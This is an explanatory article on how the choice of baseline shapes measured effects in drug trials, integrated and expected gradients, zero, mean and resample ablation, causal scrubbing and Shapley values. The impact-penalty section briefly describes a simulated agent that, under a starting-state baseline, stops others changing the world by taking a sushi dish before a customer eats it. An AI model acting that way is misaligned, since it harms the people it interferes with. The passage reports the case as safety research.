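# Choosing a Baseline: How "What Would Have Happened Otherwise" Shapes Attribution, Ablation, Impact Penalties and Counterfactual Evaluations

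## What it means to measure an effect against a baseline

A baseline is the alternative that a researcher compares with what actually happened to measure how much difference something made. Medicine, economics and much research on AI safety rely on baselines. Researchers use them to work out which parts of an image led a model to its label, which components inside a model carry out a task, how much an AI system has disturbed its surroundings, and whether a chatbot treats men and women differently. Each result is a difference between the actual outcome and the alternative the researcher chose, so choosing another baseline can change the result and sometimes reverse its sign.

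A drug trial is a good first example because the arithmetic is simple. Between November 2010 and September 2012, doctors enrolled 1,106 adults with plaque psoriasis, a chronic skin disease, and assigned each to one of four treatments: tofacitinib, a new pill, at 5 mg or 10 mg twice a day; etanercept, an established drug; or a placebo. The trial appeared in *The Lancet* as *Tofacitinib versus etanercept or placebo in moderate-to-severe chronic plaque psoriasis* (2015). Patients counted as responders if their severity score had fallen by at least three quarters after 12 weeks. *Role of Janus Kinase Inhibitors in Therapy of Psoriasis* (Słuczanowska-Głąbowska, Ziegler-Krawczyk and colleagues, 2021) gives the response rates, and the last two columns below follow by subtraction.

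| Treatment | Responders | Minus placebo | Minus etanercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tofacitinib 5 mg | 39.5% | +33.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Tofacitinib 10 mg | 63.6% | +58.0 points | +4.8 points |
| Etanercept | 58.8% | +53.2 points | 0 |
| Placebo | 5.6% | 0 | −53.2 points |

At 5 mg, tofacitinib looks good against placebo and poor against etanercept, the established drug. Both results come from the same patients in the same trial, and they don't contradict each other. At 10 mg, its advantage is much smaller against etanercept than against placebo, but still positive. *Inhibition of the JAK-STAT Pathway in the Treatment of Psoriasis* reports that the 10 mg dose was "non-inferior" to etanercept, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, and that the 5 mg dose was not. Changing the baseline usually changes the measured effect, but it reverses the conclusion only in some cases.

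The general form is:

effect = outcome in the actual case − outcome in the baseline case

In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, the statistician Paul Holland (1986) defined the effect of a treatment t on a unit u (a patient, a plot of land, a piece of laboratory equipment) as Y(u, t) − Y(u, c), where Y is the measured response and c is some other treatment. The effect is always relative to c. Holland argued that when people call A the cause of B, they are nearly always comparing A with another condition in which A is missing. But A can be missing in more than one way. For example, a psoriasis patient who does not take tofacitinib might take etanercept, a placebo, or nothing.

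*Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference* (Greenland, Robins and Pearl, 1999) also allows an effect to be measured as a ratio of the two outcomes instead of a difference, provided the outcomes are positive. This changes the units, but the result still depends on the baseline. For example, patients on 5 mg responded about seven times as often as those on placebo, and about two thirds as often as those on etanercept.

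The 10 mg dose beats the 5 mg dose by 24.1 points in both columns of the table, because each column subtracts the same baseline from both doses, so the baseline cancels. Anyone who only wants to rank the two doses can therefore ignore the choice of baseline. This often doesn't hold for the measurements that AI researchers make.

### What would have happened, and what to ask about

Asking "what would have happened otherwise" involves two questions that people often treat as one. We have to choose which alternative to ask about, and then there is the factual question of what the outcome would have been under that alternative.

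A fourth grader can spend the year on a new arithmetic programme or on the standard one, but nobody can observe the same child doing both. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers get around it in two ways. They may assume that a unit behaves the same each time, as we all assume when we flick a light switch to see what it controls. Or they may estimate an average effect over many units, using some to learn about the treatment and others to learn about the control.

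Comparing group averages can mislead if the groups differ in more than their treatment. Suppose 40% of treated patients at one hospital recover, and 30% of those same patients would have recovered untreated. The true effect is 10 points. But the researcher can't observe the 30%, and instead borrows a figure from untreated patients at a second hospital, who were sicker to begin with and recovered only 20% of the time. The researcher will then report an effect of 20 points. Greenland and colleagues write this as an identity, in which the observed difference equals the true effect plus the error in the borrowed baseline outcome. Epidemiologists call that error confounding, and much of study design, above all random assignment, is meant to reduce it.

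Those estimation methods don't determine which baseline to use. In the definition that Greenland and colleagues use, someone chooses the reference treatment before estimation begins, typically no treatment, a placebo or a standard treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) describes a control group as showing what would have happened to patients without the test treatment, or with a different treatment known to be effective. The difference between +33.9 and −19.3 comes entirely from which of these two comparisons is used.

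Better prediction can show what would have happened under each baseline, but it can't determine which baseline to use. A statistician who could foretell exactly how every patient would fare on every treatment would not need control groups. (According to the guidance, treated patients could be compared with the known untreated outcome if a disease ran a predictable enough course.) But the statistician would still have two accurate numbers for the 5 mg dose and would have to decide which one to report.

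Research on beta-blockers, a class of blood-pressure drugs, shows both kinds of disagreement. Wiysonge, Bradley and colleagues (2017), in *Beta‐blockers for hypertension*, pooled randomised trials and estimated that the risk of stroke on beta-blockers was 0.80 times the risk on placebo, but 1.24 times the risk on calcium-channel blockers, a rival class. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative efficacy of different antihypertensive drug classes for stroke prevention*, put the first ratio at 0.86 for patients with high blood pressure, with a margin of uncertainty (0.71 to 1.04) that includes no benefit. The difference between 0.80 and 0.86 is a factual disagreement about the same quantity, which more trials would narrow. More trials would not bring 0.80 and 1.24 together, because those ratios compare beta-blockers with different baselines.

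The separation isn't complete. Some alternatives are much easier to predict than others, and according to the guidance, the choice of control group affects how far bias can be reduced. A researcher may therefore settle on a baseline because its outcome is easy to measure. That can be sensible, but convenience doesn't make the comparison the one a patient or regulator needed. Although the baseline is a choice, some choices are better than others.

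### Four settings in AI research

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable constants, called weights, which a training process has tuned on examples. The network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and produces others, such as a score for each possible label. The numbers it computes in between are its activations. A gradient measures how fast an output changes when each input number changes slightly. A language model is a neural network that produces text in response to other text, called the prompt.

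A network, unlike a patient, can be observed under both conditions. An engineer can run it with the same weights on the actual input and the baseline input, then compare the outputs. This almost eliminates Holland's fundamental problem and, with it, most of the factual question. The remaining question is almost entirely which baseline to choose, which may be why collecting more data so seldom settles arguments about baselines in this field.

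Feature attribution divides a model's output for one input among the parts of that input, such as pixels or words. Sarpong and Commey (2026) observe in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every such method needs a reference point, explicit or implicit, and that most aim to divide up f(x) − f(x′), where f is the model, x the actual input and x′ the baseline input. The baseline might be a list of zeros, the average input, a blurred copy of the image, or a distribution over many inputs. One widely used method, integrated gradients, adds up the model's gradients along a path from x′ to x. The choice of baseline can change which parts appear to matter. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) points out that with an all-black image as the baseline, integrated gradients assigns no importance to black pixels, even where they make up the object in the picture.

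In attribution, the baseline doesn't cancel out as it did in the drug trial, so it can change how features rank. Suppose a toy model scores loan applicants by giving 2 points for each unit of income and 3 for each year in their current job, and an applicant has 5 units of income and 2 years in the job. Against a baseline of zeros, income earns 10 points of credit and the job earns 6. Against a baseline applicant with 4 units of income and no years in the job, income earns 2 and the job still earns 6. The job now ranks above income, though the model and the applicant are the same. This can happen because each feature has its own baseline value, whereas all the treatments in the trial shared one. In this model, changing a feature's baseline value changes only that feature's credit. The baseline can matter more in real networks, where features interact.

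Ablation measures the effect of a network's internal components, as attribution does for its inputs. The researcher replaces a component's activation with another value, runs the rest of the network as usual, and measures how much the output changes. The replacement value is the baseline. It may be zero, the component's average over many inputs, or its value on a second, chosen input, a technique known as activation patching. Researchers use the result to judge whether the component contributes to a task, and so whether it belongs to the circuit, the subset of components said to carry out the task. Suppose a component's activation is 10 on every input, and later layers are tuned to expect that. Setting it to zero may wreck the output, which makes the component look vital, but setting it to its average, which is also 10, changes nothing and makes it look idle. Zero may also be off-distribution,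 meaning unlike anything the later layers met in training. Their response may then be arbitrary, and the damage would be poor evidence of what the component normally does.

The third setting concerns agents. An agent is a program that acts repeatedly on its surroundings: at each step it receives the state (a description of how things currently stand), chooses an action, and gets a reward, a number that its training teaches it to make as large as possible over time. Designers rarely manage to write a reward that mentions everything the agent ought to leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent rewarded for crossing a room quickly, with a vase standing on the shortest path. An impact penalty is meant to protect the vase without anyone having to list it. At each step the agent receives

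task reward − β × (deviation of the current state from the baseline state)

where β sets how heavily disturbance counts. With a suitable β, walking round the vase is worth the small delay, while an agent whose task is to make an omelette will still break the eggs.

The baseline for an impact penalty is a state of the world, such as the agent's starting state or the state that would have come about had the agent done nothing, called the inaction baseline. Two states can't be subtracted like two percentages, so the designer must also choose a measure of deviation. Krakovna and colleagues separate this choice from the choice of baseline because the two can cause different problems. If the measure only registers whether the baseline state is still reachable, the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than the penalty for breaking one. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent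 has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In a simulated sushi restaurant, for example, it takes a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it. A poorly chosen baseline misleads readers of a drug trial, but in an impact penalty it becomes part of what the agent is trained to do. Outside a simulator, an inaction baseline also has to be estimated, because nobody can rerun the world with the agent switched off.

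A counterfactual evaluation tests a model's behaviour by changing one factor in a prompt, holding the rest fixed and checking whether the answer changes. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model they tested changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they left the gender alone and had one sentence in each question reworded without changing its meaning, the answers changed 14.1% of the time, a rate statistically indistinguishable from the first. This rewording is a control edit, a change that should not affect the answer. Gender appears to sway the model's diagnoses when the unedited question is the only baseline, but that apparent effect almost disappears when measured against the control edit. The choice of baseline therefore affects whether we conclude that the model is biased or just sensitive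 to small changes in wording.

Holland held that a student's schooling can be a cause of a test score but the student's gender cannot, because the same student could not have had a different gender. A tester can change "male" to "female" in a prompt, which seems to avoid this objection, but any edit that changes the gender also changes the wording. The control edit is used to estimate how much the change in wording contributes by itself.

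### Five views of the baseline

Researchers hold five different views about what the baseline should be. Some think it should represent absence, so that an effect measures what the presence of a feature or an action adds. Others prefer a typical case, such as an average or a random draw from ordinary inputs, because an input that represents absence is often unrealistic. A third group wants a case that matches the actual one in every respect except the factor under study. A fourth would compute the baseline from the model itself instead of having the researcher choose it. A fifth holds that no baseline is right in general, because the right comparison depends on the question being asked.

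## First view: the baseline should stand for absence

The obvious way to measure what something contributes is to compare what happens with it and without it. A shop owner who wants to know what a night guard is worth will ask how many thefts there would be with no guard. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) starts from the observation that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly use the absence of the cause as the comparison.

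Comparing with absence also seems to spare the researcher a choice, since there are many typical images but apparently only one way for something to be missing. People reason the same way when they compare an agent with one that does nothing, or a new model's risks with those of a world without AI. But absence is easier to picture for a guard than for a pixel, because an image file must hold a number at every position and someone has to decide which number represents absence.

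### How integrated gradients works

The gradient at the actual input may look like a good enough measure of what each feature contributes. Sundararajan and colleagues show why it isn't with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so the output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a method that uses only the gradient at that point gives x no credit, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Real networks also flatten out. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* traces an image classifier's output from the baseline to the full image, and the score for the correct label rises early and then barely changes.

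Integrated gradients avoids the flat region by starting at the baseline and collecting gradients all the way to the input. It follows a straight path, whose points are

x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1

With a black baseline, this is the picture fading up from darkness. A small step dα along the path moves feature i by (xᵢ − xᵢ′)dα. The output changes in response by about that distance times ∂f/∂xᵢ, the gradient for feature i at that point. Adding up feature i's share of the change over every step gives its attribution:

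IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

A feature's credit is its distance from the baseline times its average gradient along the path. In the one-input network, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. The distance is 2, so x gets a credit of 1, which is the whole change in output.

At each step the features' shares make up the entire change in output, and the steps together lead from f(x′) to f(x). So the attributions must satisfy

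IG₁ + IG₂ + … + IGₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

This property is called completeness. A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value. They recommend checking the total and adding steps if it is off. This check can reveal an inaccurate approximation but not a poor baseline, because completeness holds for every baseline.

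*Interpretability*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defends integrated gradients. One reader objected in the comments that we don't need completeness, the requirement that attributions add up. The reply was that without some constraint like this, the numbers would hardly count as attributions.

### Why a black image or a zero vector

Sundararajan and colleagues say that a baseline should have a model score close to zero and carry no signal. When the score is close to zero, f(x) − f(x′) is nearly f(x), so a reader can treat the attributions as dividing up the output itself. A low score doesn't guarantee that the baseline carries no signal, because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that the score for "elephant" falls to zero. Attributions measured from that photograph would partly reflect the microscope.

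A black image meets both conditions for an object classifier. They acknowledge that an image of random noise does too, but black can give cleaner pictures of edges. With the black baseline, they traced one network's grading of diabetic eye disease to a few pixels that seem to be lesions in the retina.

For text, they propose a vector of zeros. A language model first converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers, and no actual word has an embedding of all zeros. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is the limit of unimportance. That argument is sensible, but it supports using zeros to represent an unimportant word rather than an absent one.

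A small example shows how much the second condition matters. Suppose two workers each pack one box an hour for three hours. The output is f = x₁ × x₂, where x₁ is the number of workers and x₂ is the number of hours, so f(2, 3) = 6.

From the baseline (0, 0), the path is (2α, 3α). The gradient for x₁ is x₂, which averages 1.5 along the path, so the attribution to x₁ is 1.5 × 2 = 3. The gradient for x₂ is x₁, which averages 1, so the attribution to x₂ is 1 × 3 = 3. From the baseline (2, 0), x₁ doesn't change, so its attribution is 0. The gradient for x₂ is 2 throughout, so its attribution is 2 × 3 = 6. The table adds two more baselines.

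| Baseline | Output at baseline | Credit to workers | Credit to hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

All four baselines have an output of zero and leave the same 6 boxes to divide, so neither the score at the baseline nor completeness can distinguish them. Someone who holds the absence view would choose (0, 0), because only that baseline removes both features. This works here because zero workers and zero hours are the absence of workers and hours.

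### Where absence is well defined

The formula comes from a setting where zero also plainly means absence. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published it in 1974 as a way to divide the value of a joint enterprise among many small participants. When economists use it to share costs, the function gives the cost of meeting everyone's demands, and each attribution is one participant's share of the bill. *Internal Telephone Billing Rates* applies this kind of value to an organisation that buys telephone service in bulk and charges many small users for it. The rates had to be fair and had to cover all the costs, and the second requirement is the same as completeness. A user who makes no calls is absent for billing purposes, and if nobody makes calls, there is nothing to pay for.

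Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, list the assumptions of this setting: the baseline is zero demand, zero demand costs nothing, and more demand never lowers the total cost. A neural network need not behave this way. Its output for a black image may not be zero, and brightening a pixel can either raise or lower a score.

These differences undermined part of the case for the method. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues used a theorem from the cost-sharing literature to argue that only methods that add up gradients along paths satisfy completeness and three other desirable properties. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that this claim, as stated, is false for networks. They repaired it by adding a condition, roughly that no feature gets negative credit if the output never falls on the way from baseline to input. Sundararajan and colleagues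 also claimed that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable features alike. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) gives a counterexample, though it still recommends the straight line as the simplest choice.

People who agree on the baseline can still disagree about how to divide the total among the features. One example is the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, evaluated at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path from the baseline to the input. An older method, Shapley-Shubik, switches the features on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, which gives each feature half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the two results somewhat subjective.

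The theorems cover how to divide up f(x) − f(x′) once someone has chosen the baseline x′, but not how to choose it. The case for a zero baseline therefore depends on the comparison with the telephone user, which holds only if a pixel or a medical reading can be absent in the way a caller can.

### When zero is a value like any other

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* argues that a baseline of zeros often can't stand for absence. Its clearest example is a model that predicts patients' health from measurements that include blood sugar, and that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A baseline of zeros then describes a patient with a fatal reading, but the researcher wanted a patient with no reading. A normal blood sugar level will be credited with lowering the predicted risk, because it is being compared with a fatal one. And if a patient really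 did have a reading of zero, the factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′) would be zero, so blood sugar would get no attribution even though it made the model predict high risk.

Because of the same factor, a black baseline gives black pixels no credit, so the black parts of a killer whale get none. A white baseline has the same problem with white objects, and any other constant colour has it with pixels of that colour. Sarpong and Commey describe a related fault, that the scores do not separate "important to the model" from "not equal to zero".

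Defenders of the black baseline can reply that its blindness to black pixels is intended, because black means missing and a missing feature should get no credit. This reply is consistent, but it assumes that black means missing, which is the point in dispute. Black does mean missing in an image of an unlit stage, but a killer whale's black skin is part of the animal.

Experiments suggest that real image classifiers don't treat black as missing input either. For *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of photographs given to ResNet-50, a standard image network. Its predictions drifted towards a few unrelated labels, such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton", even when the least relevant patches were removed first. The network was apparently responding to the pattern of black squares.

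They then generated explanations with LIME, a method that switches regions of an image off and on, using eight different colours for "off". For the ResNet, the top-ranked regions agreed across colours little more than random rankings would. When they retrained the network on images with half the patches blacked out, its predictions became much steadier. So training can make black work as a sign of absence.

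Some networks don't need a stand-in for missing input. A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches, so Jain and colleagues could leave patches out of the set. The model usually kept its original prediction or switched to a related label, even when large parts of the image were missing. This is the best evidence for the absence view in images, because the patch really is absent and nobody has to choose a colour for it. Integrated gradients can't use this method directly, because a patch is either in the set or out of it, with no straight line between the two along which to collect gradients.

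### Other ways to represent a missing pixel

One way to address the blind spot is to average the results from a black and a white baseline, so that black pixels get some credit from the white one. But the choice of which colours to average still needs a justification. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares four other baselines, each based on a different assumption about what it means for a pixel to be missing.

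| Baseline | How to make it | What it assumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum distance | Move each pixel to whichever end of the valid range is farther from its actual value | The best comparison is the most different image | It holds a lot of information about the original, so it doesn't represent a lack of information |
| Blur | Smooth the image until the detail goes | Missing information means missing detail | Pixels that resemble their neighbours get little credit |
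| Uniform | Pick each pixel at random from the valid range | Every value is equally likely for an unknown pixel, whatever its neighbours are | Some random pixels will happen to match the real ones and hide them |
| Gaussian | Add random noise centred on the actual image | An unknown pixel is probably near its true value, and its noise is independent of its neighbours' | Chance matches again, and with little noise the picture stays visible |

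The maximum distance baseline fixes the blindness because every pixel differs from its baseline value, but it resembles a harsh negative of the photograph, which is a poor way to represent absence. Blur is closer to the everyday idea of not being able to see something. With the two random baselines, a researcher can draw many images and average the attributions, which reduces the effect of pixels that match the baseline by chance. Expected gradients does this with real training images, so its baseline looks more like a typical case than like absence.

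The article tests which baseline works best. It ranks the pixels of 1,000 images by importance under each baseline, replaces the top-ranked pixels, and measures how far the score for the correct label falls. Uniform noise does better than most of the others. Blur also does well, especially when the test itself removes pixels by blurring them. This shows the difficulty with such a test, which has to replace pixels with something and so needs its own idea of absence. The article does not name a best baseline.

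Black scored worst in a more recent comparison. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports DiffID scores for integrated gradients on 500 images: 0.156 with a baseline of zeros, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. DiffID depends on how the model responds as pixels are removed and added, and higher is better. It has the same circularity, so the gap is a stronger reason to doubt the default than to adopt blur.

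Researchers still use zero as a baseline where it has a physical meaning. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) studies networks that detect depression from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. A row of zeros in these recordings is a flat line, which the study treats as complete absence of signal. The study also uses a baseline of random noise with the same average and spread as real recordings, to check whether the explanations stay similar.

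### Switching off part of a network

Zero ablation applies the same idea to a network's internal components by replacing their outputs with zero. This is appealing in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, because each component adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. If a component adds zero, the total is the same as if the component weren't there.

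*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the method to 2019 work by Michel and colleagues. They tested the 144 attention heads of the language model BERT, the components that move information between words, and found that most contributed very little to accuracy.

Zero is the right baseline for someone who plans to delete heads to make a model smaller, because a deleted head contributes nothing. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, defends zero ablation on similar grounds. A head's output is its average over some set of inputs plus the variation around that average. Mean ablation substitutes the average and so removes only the variation, while zero ablation removes both. The study used zero ablation to test what happens when a group of heads is completely off. It treats a large drop in performance as evidence that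 the model needs the heads under complete removal, and makes no stronger claim about what they normally do.

Another defence of zero ablation is that it tests whether a circuit can produce a whole behaviour by itself. To continue the prompt "When Ann and Ben went to the shop, Ben gave a drink to" with "Ann", a model has to determine that a name comes next and which name it is. Suppose a researcher keeps a proposed circuit and replaces everything else with its average over similar prompts. Those prompts all call for a name, so the averages still carry that information, and the circuit only has to choose between Ann and Ben. If the researcher uses zeros instead, the circuit has to do both. For this reason, the post *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* recommends zero ablation to anyone who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name.

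The same post gives an example where the right answer is known, using tiny transformers whose weights were compiled from a written program. Some of the information the program needs is the same in every input. Replacing values with those from another input preserves this information, but replacing them with zeros destroys it, so a circuit needs more connections to work with zeros.

Rebuilding tests are also where zeros can most overstate how well a circuit works. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) kept only the components that carried a given prediction and replaced all the others. The model still made the same prediction in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros, 5% when they were averages and 3% when they came from other inputs. Oskin's explanation is that most of what the model writes at a given position lowers the score of the word it ends up predicting. Zeroing everything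 outside the circuit removes that effect, so the word's score can end up higher than in the intact model, and this may account for part of the circuit's success. The choice of replacement mattered much less in the opposite test, which removed the circuit and kept the rest. The prediction then changed in 81% of cases with zeros, 74% with averages and 75% with values from other inputs.

### Why zero is arbitrary when layers have biases

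A bias is a constant that a layer adds to its result whatever the input. In a network of ReLU units with no biases, an input of all zeros produces an output of all zeros, so zero is at least a neutral starting point. Adding biases removes that neutrality, because the output can then be nonzero even when the input is all zeros.

Suppose a component outputs h = g + 10, where g varies around zero from input to input and 10 is a bias. The next layer computes 2h − 20, which equals 2g. An engineer could delete both constants, so that the component outputs g and the next layer computes 2g. The two versions give the same result on every input, but setting the component's output to zero gives −20 in the first version and 0 in the second. Zero ablation would therefore make the component look vital in the first version and perhaps unused in the second.

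Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this with inputs in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They trained a network to read handwritten digits from images whose pixel values ranged from 0 (black background) to 1 (white ink). They then made a second network that took the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and adjusted its first-layer biases to cancel the shift. The two networks had the same weights and always gave the same answers, but integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gave different explanations for them, because zero stood for black in the first network and white in the second.

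Defining the baseline as the darkest value in the data, instead of zero, made the explanations match again. But this black baseline also failed when Kindermans and colleagues shifted the images by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, with the biases again cancelling the shift.

Absence is harder to define for a hidden activation than for an input pixel, because a pixel can look black to a human whatever number encodes it, while an activation has no such meaning outside the network. Apollo Research reported that it had no principled way to pick the baseline when it used integrated gradients between a network's hidden layers. If researchers treat the biases as activations too, they have to decide whether the baseline should set them to zero, although no input ever does. Zeros in one layer also may not produce zeros in the next. For example, a sigmoid unit outputs ½ when it receives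 0. Credits measured from zero in the first layer then don't add up to the activations in the second.

Biases are only part of the problem, since Oskin's model has none and its results still moved by 30 points. Still, zero isn't always a bad choice in practice. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model" but uses it anyway, and repeats its main experiments with averages as a check. The two replacements differ more when a model's average activations are further from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) disabled the units most involved in grammar in several language models, once with zeros and once with averages. In models such as Llama and Mistral, whose average activations are almost exactly zero, the accuracy losses from the two methods had correlations of 0.988 or more. In GPT-2, whose averages are often well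 away from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

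## Second view: the baseline should be the typical case

A doctor who has lost a patient's blood sugar result assumes it was probably in the usual range rather than zero, with some chance of being high or low. People who prefer a typical baseline treat every missing value as unknown in the same way, so they average over what it might have been, giving common values more weight.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* makes this argument for images. Anyone who trains a model already assumes that the training examples and future inputs come from the same distribution. The training set is a large sample from that distribution, so a researcher can use real images from it as baselines instead of deciding which colour means "missing". Physicists have done something similar with background events, the ordinary collisions among which they look for rare ones. According to *FRInGe*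 (2026), averaging over baselines taken from these events can give more meaningful attributions than a baseline of zeros.

### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, applied this idea to integrated gradients. Their method, expected gradients, averages the attributions from many baselines. Following a full path from each one would be slow, so they sample the baselines and the points along the paths together:

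1. Pick a training example x′ at random.
2. Pick a random number α between 0 and 1, and go that fraction of the way from x′ to the actual input x.
3. Multiply the gradient for feature i at that point by xᵢ − xᵢ′.
4. Repeat many times and take the average.

In symbols, with E standing for the average over random choices of x′ and α,

EGᵢ = E[(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))]

Lundstrom and colleagues give the matching version of completeness:

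EG₁ + EG₂ + … + EGₙ = f(x) − E[f(x′)]

If a model predicts a 10% risk for patients on average and 25% for this patient, the attributions add up to the 15-point difference. A normal blood sugar reading no longer gets a large credit for differing from a fatal one, because most of the patients it is compared with have normal readings too. Black pixels can also get credit, since many training images have another colour in the same place. However, the attributions take more samples to converge. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* found that, for the same number of samples, their sum was further from the correct total than with integrated gradients.

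Erion and colleagues compared the two methods on 18 benchmarks using artificial data with correlated features. Expected gradients did better on 17 of them, mostly by small margins, such as 3.731 against 3.667. But these tests are circular in the same way as the earlier comparisons of image baselines, because they hid features by replacing them with averages, random draws or imputed values, all versions of the typical case.

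### Mean ablation and resample ablation

We can write the earlier split of a component's activation, into its average and the variation around it, as

h(x) = m + v(x)

Here m is the average activation over some set of inputs, and v(x) is the difference between the activation on input x and that average. Suppose the average is 10 and the activation on the current input is 13, so v(x) is 3. On another input, picked at random, the activation is 8.

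| Ablation | Replacement value | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The constant 10 and the variation of 3 |
| Mean | 10 | The variation of 3 |
| Resample | 8 | The connection between the variation and the current input |

Resample ablation keeps both the constant and a normal amount of variation, but the variation comes from a different input. Researchers usually repeat it with many random inputs and average the results.

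Mean ablation avoids the problem that biases cause for zero ablation. Adding a constant to a component's output shifts its average by the same amount, so if the next layer cancels the constant, mean ablation has the same effect with or without it.

As in the example of Ann and Ben, mean ablation leaves out of a circuit whatever the prompts have in common. Researchers looking for circuits in Gemma, a language model from Google, chose it for this reason. They had split the model's activations into features that each respond to a recognisable property of the text. In one task, every prompt was Python code, so a feature that responds to Python was always active. Mean ablation left this feature almost unchanged, so the circuit didn't need to include it. The smaller circuit is easier to study, but it explains only how the model handles differences between Python prompts, not how it recognises Python.

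*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for resampling over mean ablation. Redwood Research thinks that when researchers say a component doesn't matter for a task, they usually mean that its output carries no information about the current input that the task needs. They can't mean that the model ignores the output completely, because then replacing it with enormous numbers would have no effect. Resampling replaces the output with the component's output on a random input. This tests the researchers' claim directly, because later layers still receive the kind of values they normally get.

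The two methods can give different results for the same component. Suppose a model has a backup component that becomes active whenever the main one's output is close to its average. Mean ablation then activates the backup, so performance hardly changes and the main component looks unimportant. Resampling replaces the main component's output with its output from a different input, so the backup stays inactive and performance drops. In this case, mean ablation shows that the model can manage without the main component, while resampling shows that the model normally relies on it.

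### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing extends resampling to a complete explanation of how a model does something. The researcher first writes the explanation as a diagram and matches each step with a part of the model. For example, suppose a model takes three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The proposed explanation is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and the third number is irrelevant.

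If the explanation is right, many replacements should be harmless. When the input is (5, 6, 7), the researcher can replace A's activation with its value on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. Anything that is irrelevant under the explanation can come from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes as many of these replacements at once as the explanation allows. It then measures the model's loss, which rises as its predictions get worse, and converts it to a score. A score of 100% means the loss is the same as the original model's, and 0% means it is as bad as when the correct answers are randomly shuffled.

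Redwood Research tested explanations of a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. Two partial explanations scored 88% and 84%, but the score fell to 72% when the researchers combined all their claims. A more detailed explanation allows more replacements, so it can fail in more ways. The researchers also studied induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. A simple explanation scored only 35%, and adding routes through which information could flow raised the score to 86%. One of the researchers later wrote that the score was still the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, and that the poor results had persuaded the team to give up interpretability research.

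### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

"Typical" can mean two things when features are related. Suppose we know a patient's age but not their blood pressure. We could average over the blood pressures of all patients, or only those of patients the same age. Researchers have argued for years about which average to use for Shapley values, the credits that come from the Shapley-Shubik method of switching features on in every possible order.

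To calculate them, we need a value v(S) for the model's output when only the features in a set S are known. The marginal version fills in the other features from the whole population:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The conditional version uses only cases that match the known features:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Sarpong and Commey point out that the two agree only when the features are independent.

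For example, a model might read only x₁, so that f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, while x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁. Both features average 0 and equal 1 in the case we want to explain.

| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the marginal version, x₁ raises the value by 1 whether it comes first or second, and x₂ never changes it, so the credits are (1, 0). In the conditional version, if we know that x₂ is 1, we also know that x₁ is 1. So whichever feature comes first raises the value by 1 and the second adds nothing, which makes the credits (½, ½).

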